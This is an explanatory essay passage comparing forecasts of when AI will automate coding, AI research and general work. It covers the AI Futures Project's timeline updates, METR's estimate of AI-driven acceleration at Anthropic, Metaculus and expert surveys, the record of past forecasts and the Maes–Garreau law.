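The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Much as Cotra's model did, the project's forecasting model projects the growth of effective computation until there is enough for an "Automated Coder", an AI system so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

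The amount of computation this requires is unknown. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe three ways of estimating it:

- Time horizons. The forecaster extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder.
- Coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI. This is the method they prefer.
- Revenue, which shows how much customers will pay for what AI can do.

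They think the first method has huge weaknesses. It is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how much horizon growth will speed up.

For coding uplift, they extrapolate the uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Suppose engineers report that AI makes them 1.5 times as fast, and that replacing them would take an uplift of 17. The excess has to grow from 0.5 to 16, which is five doublings, or two and a half years if each takes six months. If the engineers overestimate the effect and the true uplift is only 1.25, the date is just one doubling, or six months, later. The method still requires someone to choose the threshold, which is 17 in this example.

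These choices can change quickly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data from METR. He had also cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

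A larger revision followed in November. In September Anthropic had said it saw no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Then four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that progress there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

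METR's researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They now forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless progress is deliberately and substantially slowed. A company with such a system would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

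Their methods give these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, using only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

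The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of these methods rely on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic. The last row is also surprising, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of the model gave a probability below 4% to an acceleration this large. Lifland and colleagues discard the other simulations as refuted, but METR's estimate is itself very uncertain, and the true acceleration may lie between that estimate and the model's forecast. If total progress was only 1.3 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the speedup, AI's contribution was about 1.2-fold, and many of the discarded simulations could be right.

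Lifland and colleagues say that they published in a hurry and don't know why their model was wrong. They also want AI companies to pause or slow down, so their forecast applies only if the companies ignore their advice. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the move towards earlier dates but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### What each forecast dates

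Larger groups of forecasters give much later dates, partly because they are forecasting different events. In July 2026, the combined forecast of users on the website Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for a general one. The weakly general system has to pass a short list of tests, including a mathematics exam for school leavers and an old Atari game. The general system also has to assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, so its date depends partly on robotics.

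The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Because these medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%.

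In late 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of every occupation, it was a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no firm view and that the wording of the question strongly affected their answers.

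| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, extended | AI completes half of month-long software tasks | 2027 to early 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers alone are better than the best humans without AI | Probably 2027, without a slowdown |
| Metaculus | AI passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | AI passes harder tests, including one in robotics | October 2032 |
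| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if by 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

None of these events is the singularity as Kurzweil defines it, a period in which human life is irreversibly transformed. The dates of 2047 and 2050 are for something close to human-level AI, which he expects in 2029, so they don't support his date of 2045 for the singularity. The surveys' dates for such AI are about twenty years later than his, while the AI Futures Project might consider his slightly late.

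Some forecasters do expect the larger event to follow quickly. The AI Futures Project imagines recursive self-improvement after the Superhuman AI Researcher, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark now thinks full self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. But Clark's forecast is about when self-improvement becomes possible, not when it is complete, and the strength of the feedback from AI-automated research is still very uncertain.

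### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have often underestimated how soon AI would pass particular tests. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, writes that AI systems matched people much faster than expected on many recent tests, including difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

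Specialists also underestimate AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it exceeding 40 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

Older forecasts of human-level AI, including Good's in 1965 and Moravec's in 1988, were mostly too early. AI can pass a test years before it can do the job the test represents, so the experts' underestimates of AI's progress on tests don't show that their date of 2050 is too late by a similar amount. But those underestimates are a good reason to distrust any date that assumes AI will soon stop improving.

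Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the AI Futures Project's own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This is a respectable result for such a bold forecast, but it doesn't fit easily with the group's November claim that AI's effect on the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario. Both could be true if AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer, but the mismatch is also a reason to wait for better evidence than a redacted report.

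Another complaint is that forecasters choose dates that suit themselves. In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes listed colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the predicted dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy, which would be in time to save them from death. Kelly later named this the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In his version, people tend to date favourable predictions as late as possible within their own lifetimes.

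The evidence for the Maes-Garreau law is a handful of anecdotes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested it in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* (2012), using 95 predictions of human-level AI. The predicted dates ranged from well before to well after the predictors' expected deaths, with no sign of clustering around them. Many predictors of all ages chose a date 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to interest people but too distant for anyone to ask the predictor to explain a failed prediction in the near future.

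Kurzweil doesn't fit Maes's pattern well either. He was born in 1948 and will be 97 in 2045, an age he expects medicine to help him reach. The forecasters who now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 have decades to live, and their prediction can be checked within about a year.
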